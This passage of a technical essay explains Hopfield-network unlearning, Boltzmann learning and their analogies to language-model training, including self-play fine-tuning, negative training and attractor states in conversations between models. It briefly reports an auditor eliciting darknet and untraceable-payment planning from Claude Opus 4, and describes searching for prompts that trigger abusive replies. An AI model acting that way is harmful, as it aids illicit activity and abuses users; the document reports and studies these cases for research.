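Unlearning is less selective than this calculation suggests. Three patterns produce four different mixtures of this kind, because a pattern can enter the vote with all its signs reversed, and random starts lead to all four about equally often. The mixtures have no overlap with one another, but each stored pattern has an overlap of +0.5 or −0.5 with every mixture. One dream in each mixture therefore raises the energy of each mixture once, by εN/2, and the energy of each pattern four times, by εN/8 each time.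 Both totals are εN/2, so the difference in energy between patterns and mixtures does not grow.

The mixtures still disappear first, because they started with less support. After 50 dreams in each mixture, its weakest units have no input left to hold them, while the input holding each memory's units has fallen from about 1 to about 0.5. Dreams can then end only in the memories. Another 50 dreams in each memory would remove the remaining 0.5 and leave the network with nothing to recall. Even in this simplest case, unlearning weakens the memories as well as the mixtures, so it works only if someone stops it in time.

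Unlearning dreams that end in memories can also help, up to a point. If the dreams end in each memory equally often, unlearning shrinks all the connections in the same proportion. This doesn't change the sign of any neuron's total input, so recall stays the same. If one memory attracts more dreams than the others, unlearning weakens it relative to them. This explains why the five memories in the 1983 simulation became more equally accessible.

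### Why random starts find useful targets

Unlearning weakens whichever states the network settles into, so it helps only if those are the states that need weakening. Hopfield and colleagues pointed out that this happens partly because deep valleys tend to be wide, so random starts mostly lead to the states that dominate the network. They admitted that this is a better explanation of the more even access to memories than of why spurious states are so sensitive to unlearning.

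Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023) give a fuller explanation in *Eigenvector dreaming*. Any table of symmetric connections breaks down into N independent directions, called eigenvectors. Each direction assigns a number to every unit, and the connections multiply activity along it by a fixed factor, its eigenvalue. When several stored patterns share a feature, the direction for that feature gets a large eigenvalue. Directions that distinguish one pattern from the rest may get small ones. At a load of 0.4, the eigenvalues of the directions that carry the memories range from about −0.26 to 2.26, although nobody intended any memory to count for more than another.

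A random starting state has a small component along every eigenvector of the connection matrix. As the network settles, it amplifies the components with the largest eigenvalues, so the fixed point tends to lie along those eigenvectors. The anti-Hebbian update then lowers their eigenvalues. Benedetti and colleagues found in simulations that unlearning gradually flattened the largest eigenvalues into a plateau, while most of the eigenvectors hardly changed. Once the eigenvalues along the memory directions are nearly equal, the connections barely distort a stored pattern, so the network reproduces it.

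They tested this account by replacing the dreams with a procedure that never settles into a spurious state. At each step, their program found the direction with the largest eigenvalue and reduced that eigenvalue. The network could then recall its memories exactly up to a load of about 0.55, or 0.57 in a simplified version, compared with 0.59 for ordinary unlearning. Most of the benefit of unlearning therefore seems to come from evening out correlations among the memories, and spurious states seem useful mainly because they show where those correlations are strongest.

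*Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) studies another method that does not require the network to settle. In this method, units sometimes take the wrong sign at random, and the amount of randomness is called the temperature. At high temperature the network never settles into any memory, but some pairs of units still agree more often than they would by chance. These correlations contain much information about spurious states and are only weakly affected by any particular memory. The method subtracts a multiple of them from the connection strengths in a single step.

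Takeuchi and colleagues analysed an approximate form of this rule. At one setting of strength and temperature, they estimate that the network can hold a load of 0.272, about twice the ordinary limit, and the best settings reach about 0.4. The good settings form a narrow crescent when plotted, so the result depends heavily on both numbers. At very high temperatures, the best version of the rule turns the connection matrix J into a multiple of (2 + α)J − J², where α is the load. At a load of 0.4, this leaves a direction that began at 2.26 much weaker than one that began at 1. This correction is cruder than flattening, and the rule makes it only once, whereas the loop of dreams samples the network again after every change. That may be why the estimated capacity is lower, although the approximation could shift the figures.

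### When to stop

In *Supervised perceptron learning vs unsupervised Hebbian unlearning*, Benedetti, Ventura and colleagues (2022) measured how long unlearning remains useful. For every unit in every memory, they calculated the stability, which is the unit's input in the correct direction, scaled by the size of its connections. If the lowest stability in the network is above zero, every memory is an exact fixed point. During unlearning, the lowest stability rises from below zero, peaks, and then falls below zero again.

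The number of dreams needed is proportional to N/ε. For 240 memories in 800 units, with ε = 0.01, the fitted formulas imply that all the memories become stable after about 12,000 dreams. The lowest stability peaks at about 20,500 dreams, and the first unit becomes unstable again at about 27,000. This window shrinks as the load rises and closes at a load of 0.589.

The best time to stop unlearning is near the start of the window. Benedetti and colleagues found that the basins of attraction were widest just as the last memory became stable, and that they narrowed again while the lowest stability was still rising. With the basins at their widest, the network corrected damaged memories as well as one trained with the symmetric perceptron, a supervised method that checks every memory at every step and adjusts the connections until each unit has a safe margin. The two methods also produced similar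 connections. This is impressive because unlearning is never given the memories, although the Hebbian connections it starts from already contain them.

Choosing when to stop unlearning is harder without the stored patterns. Someone who still has them can test the network and stop once every pattern is stable. Otherwise the only guide is a formula for the number of dreams, which requires knowing the load and assumes that the patterns are random.

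Unlearning for too long is much worse than stopping early. Once the large eigenvalues form a plateau, further dreams lower the whole plateau. In the simplified version that Benedetti and colleagues analysed in 2023, this continues at loads below 0.5 until every connection reaches zero. Semenov and Shuvalova studied a related unlearning algorithm in 1995 and found that when it failed, memory broke down completely. Smaller steps make it easier to stop in time and, up to a limit, improve the best recall that unlearning can reach, but they require more dreams.

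### How much more the network can hold

With plain Hebbian storage, a large network can hold about 138 random patterns for every 1,000 units, a load of 0.138. Beyond that, it abruptly loses all of them. Unlearning raises the maximum load to 0.589 ± 0.003 if every unit of every memory must be correct.

These figures use different standards. Plain Hebbian storage at any fixed load leaves a few wrong units in each memory of a large network, so 0.138 allows small errors. *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi, 2026) applied this looser standard to both methods, counting a memory as recalled if the network, started in that memory, settled into a state that differed from it in no more than 2% of units. On that test, unlearning works up to a load of more than 0.8, with a rough estimate of 0.86 for very large networks. The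 gain under the same standard is therefore about sixfold, whereas comparing 0.138 with 0.59 would suggest about fourfold.

The test checks only whether the network stays in a stored memory when it starts there. It doesn't show that the network can recover the memory from a badly damaged copy, which is the purpose of this kind of memory. Recovery gets harder as the network stores more patterns, because the basins of attraction shrink. No rule can store more than N random patterns exactly in N units with symmetric connections, so unlearning comes fairly close to the theoretical limit.

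### Learning and dreaming together

A natural way to prevent unlearning from destroying memories is to keep storing them. Fachechi and colleagues designed a rule that removes mixtures and consolidates memories at the same time, and it reaches the theoretical limit of 1. Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, reach it with a particularly simple loop, which they call daydreaming. Each step picks one stored pattern ξ at random, lets the network settle from a random start into a fixed point σ, and updates every connection:

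J_ij ← J_ij + (1/(τN)) (ξ_i ξ_j − σ_i σ_j)

The number τ controls the step size. The first term strengthens a real memory, and the second weakens whatever the network produces by itself. If random starts lead to the stored patterns equally often, the two terms cancel on average and the connections stop drifting, whereas unlearning alone has no such resting point. Training Boltzmann machines, a family of networks with random updates, involves the same opposition between data and the network's own samples.

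Serricchio and colleagues could run daydreaming indefinitely without damaging the memories. At a load of 0.4, almost three times the Hebbian limit, a network of 1,000 units could typically restore a memory after about 15% of the units were flipped. Stored patterns remained stable up to a load of 1, although by then their basins of attraction had shrunk to almost nothing. However, the program must keep the original patterns and present them repeatedly. Crick and Mitchison wanted a procedure for a sleeping brain that has no access to the outside world, so daydreaming would suit their purpose only if the brain could also replay its true memories and tell them apart from the rest.

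Marinari and colleagues tested how closely learning and dreaming must balance by alternating L learning steps with D dreaming steps of the same size, in networks of 200 units at a load of 0.8. Recall was good only when L and D were nearly equal. With more dreaming than learning, the network forgot everything, and with too little dreaming, the spurious states survived. Marinari and colleagues therefore describe daydreaming as finely tuned, while Serricchio and colleagues describe it as needing almost no tuning. Both descriptions are fair, because daydreaming fixes the balance at one learning step for each dreaming step, which leaves the user little to adjust.

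The need for balance is much weaker if the connections have a maximum strength. Marinari and colleagues capped the strength of each connection, which they argue is more realistic because a real synapse cannot grow forever. An overloaded Hebbian network normally loses all its memories, but one with capped connections gradually replaces its oldest memories with new ones. It also holds far fewer memories at a time.

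Dreaming recovers part of this loss. At a load of 0.4, a bounded network with Hebbian storage alone recalls about 0.043 patterns per unit, or 11% of the patterns it was given. After one dreaming phase of the best length, it recalls about 0.139 patterns per unit, or 35%. Both estimates are extrapolated from simulations to very large networks.

When they alternated learning and dreaming in a bounded network at a load of 1.2, a wide range of combinations worked. The best results came from 20 to 40 learning steps followed by 50 to 120 dreaming steps, each a tenth as strong as a learning step, so learning outweighed dreaming in total. Moderate departures from the best combination did little harm, but a large excess of dreaming wiped out all the memories.

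This is encouraging for Crick and Mitchison's theory, since evolution could more easily find a wide range of workable settings than an exact balance. It is less attractive for engineering, because bounds make unlearning safer to use but reduce the network's capacity. At a load of 0.4, a network without bounds can recall all of its patterns if the amount of dreaming is right, whereas a bounded one loses about two thirds of them.

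### Better learning rules and over-strong memories

If mixtures come from a crude storage rule, using a better rule may make more sense than removing the mixtures afterwards. This objection led Kinouchi and Kinouchi to treat over-strong memories, rather than mixtures, as the main target of unlearning. They point out that rules which learn patterns step by step can store up to 2N patterns without a sudden collapse, if the connections are allowed to be asymmetric.

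The objection holds for engineering. Anyone who still has the patterns can train the network on them directly, and the symmetric perceptron does at least as well as unlearning without any risk of erasing everything. The pseudo-inverse rule stores up to N patterns exactly, even if they are correlated. But the perceptron rule uses all the patterns at every step, and the pseudo-inverse rule needs them all at once, plus a calculation over the entire network that no individual connection could carry out. Unlearning has neither requirement, so it remains useful when the patterns are no longer available or when each connection can respond only to the two units it joins.

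Unlearning can weaken over-strong memories, which a better storage rule may not prevent. Suppose a Hebbian network stores one pattern with three times the normal weight. The pattern's energy is about −1.5N instead of −0.5N, and a disproportionate share of random starts settle into it. Each dream that ends there removes ε from the pattern's weight, so at ε = 0.01 about 200 such dreams reduce the weight from 3 to the normal 1.

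Kinouchi and Kinouchi simulated a more elaborate version with 100 units, three normal patterns, and three strong patterns with three times the weight. The network did not stop at a fixed point, because each pattern it visited became temporarily weaker and let it move on to another. At first it circled among the three strong patterns and could not reach the normal ones. Once permanent unlearning began, the strong patterns lost stability and the normal ones gained it, until the network visited all six. The normal patterns were most stable after a moderate amount of dreaming, so here too the dreaming could go on for too long. They intended the simulation as an illustration, and six patterns in 100 units is well below the load at which mixtures become a serious problem.

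This changes the main target of unlearning, but not the way it works. A memory stored with three times the normal weight is a direction with a large eigenvalue, so the flattening that removes mixtures also weakens it. Such a memory is also closer to what Hopfield and colleagues wanted to fix, since they began with memories that were too easy to reach.

### Unstored states worth keeping

Most of this research uses random patterns, so any unstored stable state is clearly an error. But real data have structure, and an unstored stable state may be a reasonable generalisation. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes how attractors can form near unstored examples that come from the same source as the network's memories.

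Serricchio and colleagues saw something similar when they applied daydreaming to black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each 14 by 14 pixels. The network of 196 units could reliably store somewhere between 80 and 160 images, and beyond that the individual images stopped being stable. After training on about 10,000 images, however, the network responded the same way to training digits and new ones. Its attractors had an overlap of about 0.75 with individual images of both kinds, and about 0.85 with the average image of a digit. These attractors are spurious by the strict definition, but it is useful for such a network to learn what a typical 3 looks like.

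Unlearning can destroy states like these along with the harmful ones. *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (2026) summarises earlier work on networks that store many noisy examples of a few underlying patterns. Dreaming first removes mixtures of examples from different classes, which correspond to nothing real. If it stops at the right moment, mixtures of examples from the same class survive, and these are close to the pattern the examples share. Getting this result requires knowing the examples' classes, or having some other way to recognise a useful mixture, because the anti-Hebbian update treats all mixtures alike.

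## What carries over to language models and what does not

A Hopfield network can unlearn states without anyone judging them, because random starts tend to lead to the states that dominate the network. The Boltzmann machine makes it easier to see whether a language model could also do without a judge, because it has the symmetric connections of a Hopfield network but, like a language model, assigns a probability to everything it might produce.

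### Waking and dreaming in a Boltzmann machine

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, described a network whose units switch on and off partly at random. If turning a unit on would lower the energy by ΔE, it turns on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE/T)), where T is the temperature. The network never stops changing, but after a long enough run the share of time it spends in each state becomes steady:

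P(s) = exp(−E(s)/T) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all states, so the probabilities add up to one. This is the softmax again, except that a state gets a high probability from a low energy instead of a high score.

During training, each example from the data fixes the states of some units, the visible ones, while the hidden units remain free. The learning rule compares two measurements for every pair of connected units:

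Δw_ij = ε (p_ij − p′_ij)

Here p_ij is the probability that units i and j are both on while the data fix the visible units, p′_ij is the same probability when the network runs freely, and ε sets the step size. If two units are on together 30% of the time with data and 50% of the time without, the weight of their connection falls by 0.2ε. Learning stops when the two probabilities are equal for every pair. Ackley and colleagues showed that the rule reduces a measure of how far the network's distribution is from the data's, although with hidden units learning can get stuck before the two distributions match.

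In *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, Hinton calls these two phases waking and sleeping. While awake, the network strengthens connections between units that are on together, and while dreaming it weakens such connections, which raises the energy of its own fantasies. This closely resembles Crick and Mitchison's proposal, and the 1985 paper thanks both Crick and Hopfield. But a Boltzmann machine can unlearn a dream that isn't a fault. According to the blog post *Dreaming and Sampling*, Hinton explained years earlier that the brain might make dreamed events less likely simply because they did not happen that day. Waking experience can restore anything true that dreaming weakens.

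The sleeping phase is expensive. As *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) explains, Z depends on every state at once, so exact measurements need long free runs, and large networks are slow to reach equilibrium. A language model avoids this problem because it chooses one token at a time from a limited vocabulary, and the softmax computes the sum exactly. For each token of training text, the push on the score of token i is

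(1 if i is the token that came next, otherwise 0) − p(i)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the second one comes next. Training pushes their scores by −0.67, +0.76 and −0.09, because it adds 1 for the token that came next and subtracts each token's probability p(i). The added 1 corresponds to waking and the subtraction to dreaming, averaged over the whole vocabulary without drawing any samples. Ordinary pretraining therefore already unlearns the model's own expectations at each token.

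Pretraining has a sleeping phase built in, but it happens only after stretches of real text. When a model writes by itself, it continues its own sentences, and a small error can lead it into text unlike anything in the training data. Samples of whole answers can reveal these faults, which is a reason to use them as negatives too.

### Self-play fine-tuning

The closest language-model counterpart to Boltzmann learning is probably the method that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call SPIN. It starts from a model that has already had ordinary fine-tuning on a set of prompts and good answers. In each round, the current model writes its own answer y′ to every prompt x. Training then adjusts a copy of the model to favour the dataset's answer y over y′, using the loss

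L = average of ℓ( λ log[p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)] − λ log[p_new(y′|x) / p_old(y′|x)] )

where ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)). The loss falls when the copy raises the dataset's answer, relative to the old model, by more than it raises the old model's answer. The copy then becomes the old model for the next round. Nobody has to mark the model's answers as bad. They serve as negatives only because the model wrote them.

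Chen and colleagues proved that the process can rest only where the model's distribution matches that of the dataset. In the ideal case, one round turns the old distribution into one proportional to

p_old(y|x) · (p_data(y|x) / p_old(y|x))^(1/λ)

Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, while the dataset contains them equally often. With λ = 2, one round lowers the 0.9 to 0.75, and the next lowers it to about 0.63. An answer that the model gives too often becomes rarer, and the changes shrink as the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the data, much as in a Boltzmann machine.

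Using 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised the average score of a model with about 7 billion weights on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the later ones less. Two further passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset of 200,000 examples added less than one point, so SPIN's gain did not come merely from seeing good answers again. From the second round on, half of the negatives came from the previous round's model, which makes the procedure somewhat less on-policy than its description suggests.

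The method treats the dataset's answers as human, but OpenAI's models generated the dialogues. The mathematics still holds, since it works for any target distribution, but the method can only make a model resemble its target. If 1% of the target answers are abusive, the method stops correcting a model for abuse once it is abusive 1% of the time.

### Why lowering every sample has no average effect

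Crick and Mitchison's procedure has neither a dataset to compare with nor a scorer. The simplest translation to a language model would be to sample answers and lower the probability of every one. On average, the first step of such training does nothing. For any model whose probabilities add up to one,

Σ_x p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ_x ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ_x p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The left-hand side is the average push from the model's own samples. Because the total probability is always 1, no change in the weights can lower the probability of every output at once.

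Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Training can change only z, the score of A minus the score of B, which starts at about 2.2. A small increase in z raises log p(A) at a rate of 0.1 and lowers log p(B) at a rate of 0.9. With a learning rate of η, a step that lowers log p(A) moves z down by 0.1η, and a step that lowers log p(B) moves z up by 0.9η. In ten typical draws, the program lowers A nine times and B once, so the total change in z is −0.9η + 0.9η = 0.

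The same result holds for a Boltzmann machine. Ackley and colleagues give the rate at which a connection changes the log-probability of a state. At temperature 1 it is s_i s_j − p′_ij, where p′_ij is the average of s_i s_j while the network dreams. This rate averages to the waking value minus the dreaming value over the data, and to zero over states the network dreamed. The sleeping phase affects Boltzmann learning only because the network subtracts s_i s_j without the p′_ij correction and balances it against real data.

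Although the average update is zero, individual samples still push z up or down, so training adds noise to the weights. Repeated gradient ascent on a fixed batch of unscored samples is worse, because the updates have no overall direction at first but then amplify any chance change in p(A). Suppose the batch contains nine As and one B, and chance moves p(A) from 0.90 to 0.89. The nine As now push z down by 0.99η in total, while the B pushes it up by only 0.89η, so p(A) falls further. If chance had instead moved p(A) to 0.91, the batch would have pushed it higher.

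The result also applies to the start of each round of self-play fine-tuning. The new and old models are then identical, so every pair has equal weight and the negatives cancel on average. The expected first step is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's answers. The negatives affect the average update only after the new model has diverged from the old one, which generated them.

### Why Hopfield unlearning avoids the problem

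Hopfield unlearning differs from this procedure because its anti-Hebbian update raises a state's energy instead of lowering its log-probability, so it doesn't correct for the network's other states. An equivalent update for a language model would reduce the raw score of whatever output the program drew, so the scores of frequent outputs would fall faster on average than those of rare ones. With A and B, the average reductions per draw would be 0.9η and 0.1η, so A's lead would shrink by an average of 0.8η.

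A Hopfield network also settles before each update, so far more of its samples come from deep, wide valleys than would at a high temperature. The nearest equivalent in a language model is to sample at a low temperature and then train at the normal temperature of 1. If a share q of the samples are A and the model gives A a probability of p, lowering the probability of every sample changes z by −η(q − p) on average.

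| Sampling temperature | Share of draws that are A | Average change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | −0.088η |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | +0.150η |

Low-temperature samples therefore give unlearning a direction without a scorer. Unlearning them flattens the distribution until A and B are equally likely, much as unlearning evens out access to the memories in a Hopfield network. Unlearning high-temperature samples would have the opposite effect, making the model's most likely output even more likely.

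Flattening suits a Hopfield network because its stored memories should all be about equally easy to recall, but a language model's unequal probabilities are most of what it has learned. After a question about the capital of France, for example, unlearning low-temperature samples moves the model towards giving "Paris" and "Lyon" equal probability. Crick and Mitchison could use noise to select what to unlearn because they expected useful memories to need a specific signal to evoke them. In a well-trained language model, however, the most readily produced outputs are often correct.

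### Lowering only the bad samples

With a scorer, the samples no longer cancel. Call the total probability of all unwanted outputs P(bad). Its gradient is

∇P(bad) = Σ_{x in bad} p(x) ∇log p(x)

This is the sum that came to zero above, restricted to the bad outputs. To descend this gradient, the program samples from the current model, discards every output the scorer accepts, and takes an equal step against each one that remains. Lowering the probability of bad on-policy samples is thus gradient descent on P(bad). If B is the bad output in the example, one draw in ten raises z by 0.9η and the others leave it unchanged, for an average increase of 0.09η per draw.

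This is the strongest argument for self-generated negatives. The samples focus training on the bad outputs the model is most likely to produce, so nobody has to guess them in advance. But the argument holds only for fresh samples. He and colleagues drew all their harmful answers before treatment, so their gradient ascent followed this gradient only at the start.

The signal weakens as training makes bad outputs rarer. In the two-output example, its average size is P(bad) × (1 − P(bad)), which is 0.09 when P(bad) is 10% but about 0.001 when it is 0.1%. With η = 0.1, reducing P(bad) from 10% to 1% takes about 950 draws, and reaching 0.1% takes roughly 9,000 more. The two stages use about the same number of bad samples, 25 and then 23, but finding them takes about ten times as many draws in the second stage. Taking one full step per bad sample, however many draws it takes to find one, keeps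 the steps large and amounts to descent on log P(bad). It doesn't reduce the number of draws needed to find each bad sample, so rare outputs need separate methods.

A real model has billions of weights instead of one, so making one insult less likely usually does the same to similar insults, and P(bad) may fall much faster than in the example. Harmless text that shares those weights may become less likely too. P(bad) also depends on the prompts. Training acts on the average over the chosen prompts, so it does not directly target a behaviour that appears only with other prompts.

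One advantage of fading is that a language model is no longer updated once all its samples pass the scorer, whereas unlearning in a Hopfield network goes on weakening memories after the spurious states have gone. This stopping point depends on the scorer being right. If the scorer flags harmless answers by mistake, training will go on making them less likely, and if it misses a kind of abuse, training will not penalise it.

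Also, a network can correct only the faults it generates. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) shows this in a model of the brain that splits Boltzmann learning into two kinds of rule. The network learns associations while awake and unlearns them while asleep. It learns prohibitions, or patterns that must not occur, while asleep. Dreaming a pattern strengthens the inhibition against it, and meeting that pattern in real data weakens the inhibition. When the network was trained on 1,000 solved Sudoku puzzles, the share of its dreams that were valid Sudoku grids rose from 0% to 100% over 60 simulated nights.

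By then the network had stored 98.6% of the puzzle's 7,290 prohibitions, the ones its dreams had violated. Lacking the other 1.4% did not make its dreams worse. In a language model, though, a new prompt could later lead the model to break the equivalent of a rule that training never tested. The Sudoku network also had an unusually good substitute for a scorer, because every solved puzzle obeys all the rules, whereas ordinary text contains many examples of what a developer wants to forbid.

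### What a language model settles into

A model that answers one prompt samples a text and stops, without settling into a stable state. Something like an attractor can appear only when the model's output becomes its next input, which happens with every token it writes and also when one answer serves as the next prompt.

Repetition is the clearest case. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 750 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable token. After a few sentences about a lunar crater, one continuation repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. Consecutive repeated sentences make up only about 0.02% of the human text, so the model had hardly any examples to copy.

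To see why the model got stuck, they repeated a sentence by hand and measured the probability of each token in the next repetition. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens had become more probable. Further repetitions raised the probabilities almost steadily to a ceiling, even when the repeated text was a string of random words. The probabilities rose faster for sentences that were likely to begin with. Crick and Mitchison called this behaviour obsession. The loop has a basin of attraction of a kind, since each repetition makes escape less likely. Random sampling often avoids the loop, because it produces sentences that are less probable to start with and an unlikely token can break the repetition.

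Low-temperature negatives make more sense here than they did for "Paris", because repetition appears when the model picks its most probable tokens. Xu and colleagues made negatives more simply, by copying sentences from the training text and repeating each one many times. They then taught the model to give every repetition a lower probability than the one before. This reduced repetition without harming ordinary prediction, and it didn't require the model's own samples because repeated sentences are easy to construct.

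Longer loops are harder to notice. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked several models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The texts soon alternated between two forms, with each paraphrase resembling the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact match with that earlier text, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A single direct paraphrase differed from its source by a distance of 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32 on this scale.

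The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts, alternated between four models, or raised the temperature until the text stopped making sense. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Their default procedure encouraged convergence because it generated ten paraphrases in each round and kept the most probable one. Picking one at random instead weakened the cycle.

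The cycle is an awkward target for unlearning because it persists across models and seems to come largely from the task. If a text is a good paraphrase of the one that follows it, returning to it is a reasonable answer. Translating back and forth between two languages produces the same pattern. Training one model to make its two favoured phrasings less likely might only make it alternate between the next two.

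### Recurring themes in conversations between models

Conversations between copies of a model can converge on a theme instead of a fixed text. In 2025, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state in the system card (technical report) for its model Claude Opus 4. According to Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interview with researchers at the company, conversations between two copies typically turned to consciousness and philosophy almost immediately, then to escalating gratitude, and ended in something like bliss. Anthropic also found that the model reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, some of which had assigned it a harmful role.

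Conversations between other models also tend towards particular endings. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compared seven models debating 20 controversial topics. When a model debated itself, the conversation moved towards a region of similar text that depended more on the model than on the topic. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used another model to sort conversations into six phases, the last two of which were spiritual. It found that four of the models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5) reached the spiritual phases before the dialogue was half over and stayed there. In a forum test titled *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, one pair ended up exchanging the lines "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" word for word.

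These are attractors in the broad sense that many starting points lead to the same place. The comparison with a Hopfield network is loose, because researchers use an automated judge or a measure of text similarity to decide what counts as the same place, and they stop after a few dozen turns without knowing whether the conversation would have left it later.

An attractor, the behaviour a conversation settles into, may not be the behaviour anyone wants to remove. In one of Anthropic's tests, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour from Claude Opus 4, which began by planning a network of darknet nodes and untraceable payments and ended by writing mystical verse. A procedure that weakened attractors would have targeted the verse rather than the darknet plan.

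### Attention as a Hopfield network

There is a more literal link between the two kinds of network. Language models use a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier tokens. For the current token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, q, and for each earlier token t it computes a key, k_t, and a value, v_t. The result is a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ_t softmax_t( β q · k_t ) v_t

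where β is a fixed scaling factor. In some newer versions of the Hopfield network, called modern Hopfield networks, the units take continuous values, and a state s updates to

s ← Σ_μ softmax_μ( β s · ξ^μ ) ξ^μ

If the keys and values are the same, one step of attention is one step of recall in a modern Hopfield network. This does not establish that a language model stores memories as a Hopfield network does, or that unlearning would work on it as it did on Hopfield networks in 1983.

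The patterns ξ in this comparison are the tokens of the current text. The model computes them again for each prompt and does not use them after the conversation ends. Deleting words from the prompt is enough to remove their patterns from this kind of memory. A lasting tendency to be abusive depends on the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, and on many other weights outside attention. The equation does not describe how training stored anything in those weights.

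Attention also takes a single step in each layer, with different weights each time and other calculations in between, so the model generally doesn't settle into a fixed point. Even if it did, the fixed point would be a list of numbers inside the model rather than a sentence of output. An unwanted answer results from many such steps over many tokens, and its probability doesn't correspond to the depth of one valley.

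The equation may still help to explain repetition. Each time a sentence recurs, attention has another copy to match, and the copies' combined attention weight grows towards a ceiling. This fits the curves that Xu and colleagues measured, though they did not test this explanation. If it is right, the repeated text causes the loop, and the model's weights supply only a general tendency to copy, which models need to repeat a name correctly.

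### By-products and learned behaviour

Some faults of language models resemble the spurious states of a Hopfield network, because they are by-products of learning other things. Others are much more like stored memories, because the training data contained the behaviour and the model learned it correctly.

Repetition loops are by-products, since people almost never write that way. Abuse is mostly learned, because the internet contains a lot of it. Invented facts can be either, since a model may have read a false statement or combined true ones, as the network in Hopfield's example combined "Walter" with "grey". In an example from Chen and colleagues, their model was asked how commuters travel in Southampton and answered that 55% use cars and 23% public transport, figures it had probably made up. The dataset's answer gave no percentages, and after a round of self-play training the model's answer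 no longer gave any.

The spiritual conversations are also partly learned and partly a by-product. *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's statement that the state emerged without intentional training. Scott Alexander argues in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that training made Claude friendly, compassionate and curious, or "kind of a hippie", and that when two copies talk, each turn amplifies this slight leaning. On this account, the personality is learned and only its extreme form is a by-product.

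The differences between versions of Claude partly support Alexander's account. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's later tests, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations per model. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations, and performativity for Claude Opus 4.6, in about 46%. The feedback loop was the same each time, so the change of topic must come from the models. Models from several companies reach the spiritual phases, which also suggests a shared source, perhaps similar training data or the similar personalities that developers aim for.

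How a behaviour arises affects which methods can find it. Comparing the model's samples with data works well for by-products, which appear far more often in the samples than in the data. It can't find a learned behaviour that the model reproduces as often as it appears in the data, so removing abuse requires either a scorer or a dataset that someone has already cleared of abuse.

Hopfield networks offer little guidance on removing learned behaviour from language models. Hebbian storage adds each pattern separately, so in principle anyone who knows the unwanted pattern can subtract exactly what storing it added without changing the others. Language models do not store texts separately, so nobody can subtract one this way. The unlearning loop does not remove unwanted memories either, since its purpose is to preserve the stored ones.

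The experiment by He and colleagues counts against self-generated negatives even for by-products, where they should work best. The model's harmful answers were a by-product of training on insecure code, yet gradient ascent on the code worked much better than gradient ascent on the answers.

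## Finding the model's own bad outputs

To train a model against its own bad outputs, researchers first have to find them. What they find depends on the prompts, the sampling method and the scorer. In an experiment with insecure code, He and colleagues showed that a poor set of negative examples can do more harm than good. Other researchers have had better results, mostly by putting more work into the search.

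### Negative training for dialogue

The idea predates today's chatbots. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, applied it to small networks that wrote replies in a conversation. They trained these networks on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, telephone calls from the Switchboard collection, and film subtitles. The networks were likely to give abusive replies to certain messages, and they answered a great many others with "i don't know".

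To find abusive replies, He and Glass worked backwards from the reply to the message, as they had in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018). They wrote 500 malicious sentences, and a program searched for a message that would make each one a likely reply. On the Ubuntu data, a sentence counted as a hit if the model gave every word in it a higher probability than it typically gave the words of real replies. For example, a harmless message beginning "ok give me a minute" made "no one will help you" a likely reply. The program took gradient ascent steps to make each hit less likely until it no longer counted as a hit, with ordinary training steps on real conversations in between. Then it repeated the search on the changed model.

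After 20 rounds, the hit rate on the Ubuntu list had fallen from 16.4% to zero. He and Glass kept a second list of similar sentences out of training. The hit rate on that list fell from 12.6% to 2%, and to zero when they added 2,000 paraphrases to the training list. The Switchboard model generalised less well. Its hit rate on the second list fell from 27.6% to 13.4%, and to 2.6% with the paraphrases.

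These negatives were only partly the model's own, because people wrote the sentences and the model assigned their probabilities. The search also found messages that few users would send. When He and Glass required the message to be about as plausible as ordinary conversation, the initial hit rate on the Ubuntu list fell from 16.4% to 7.8%.

They used real samples from the model to reduce its overuse of "i don't know". The program generated a reply to each training message by always picking the most probable next word, and trained the model against any reply whose share of recent replies exceeded a chosen limit. In the Switchboard model, this reduced the share of the most common reply from 37.4% to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% share of the most common reply in the human conversations. Human judges who compared single replies preferred the new model's reply 36% of the time and the old model's reply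 18% of the time, and called the rest a tie.

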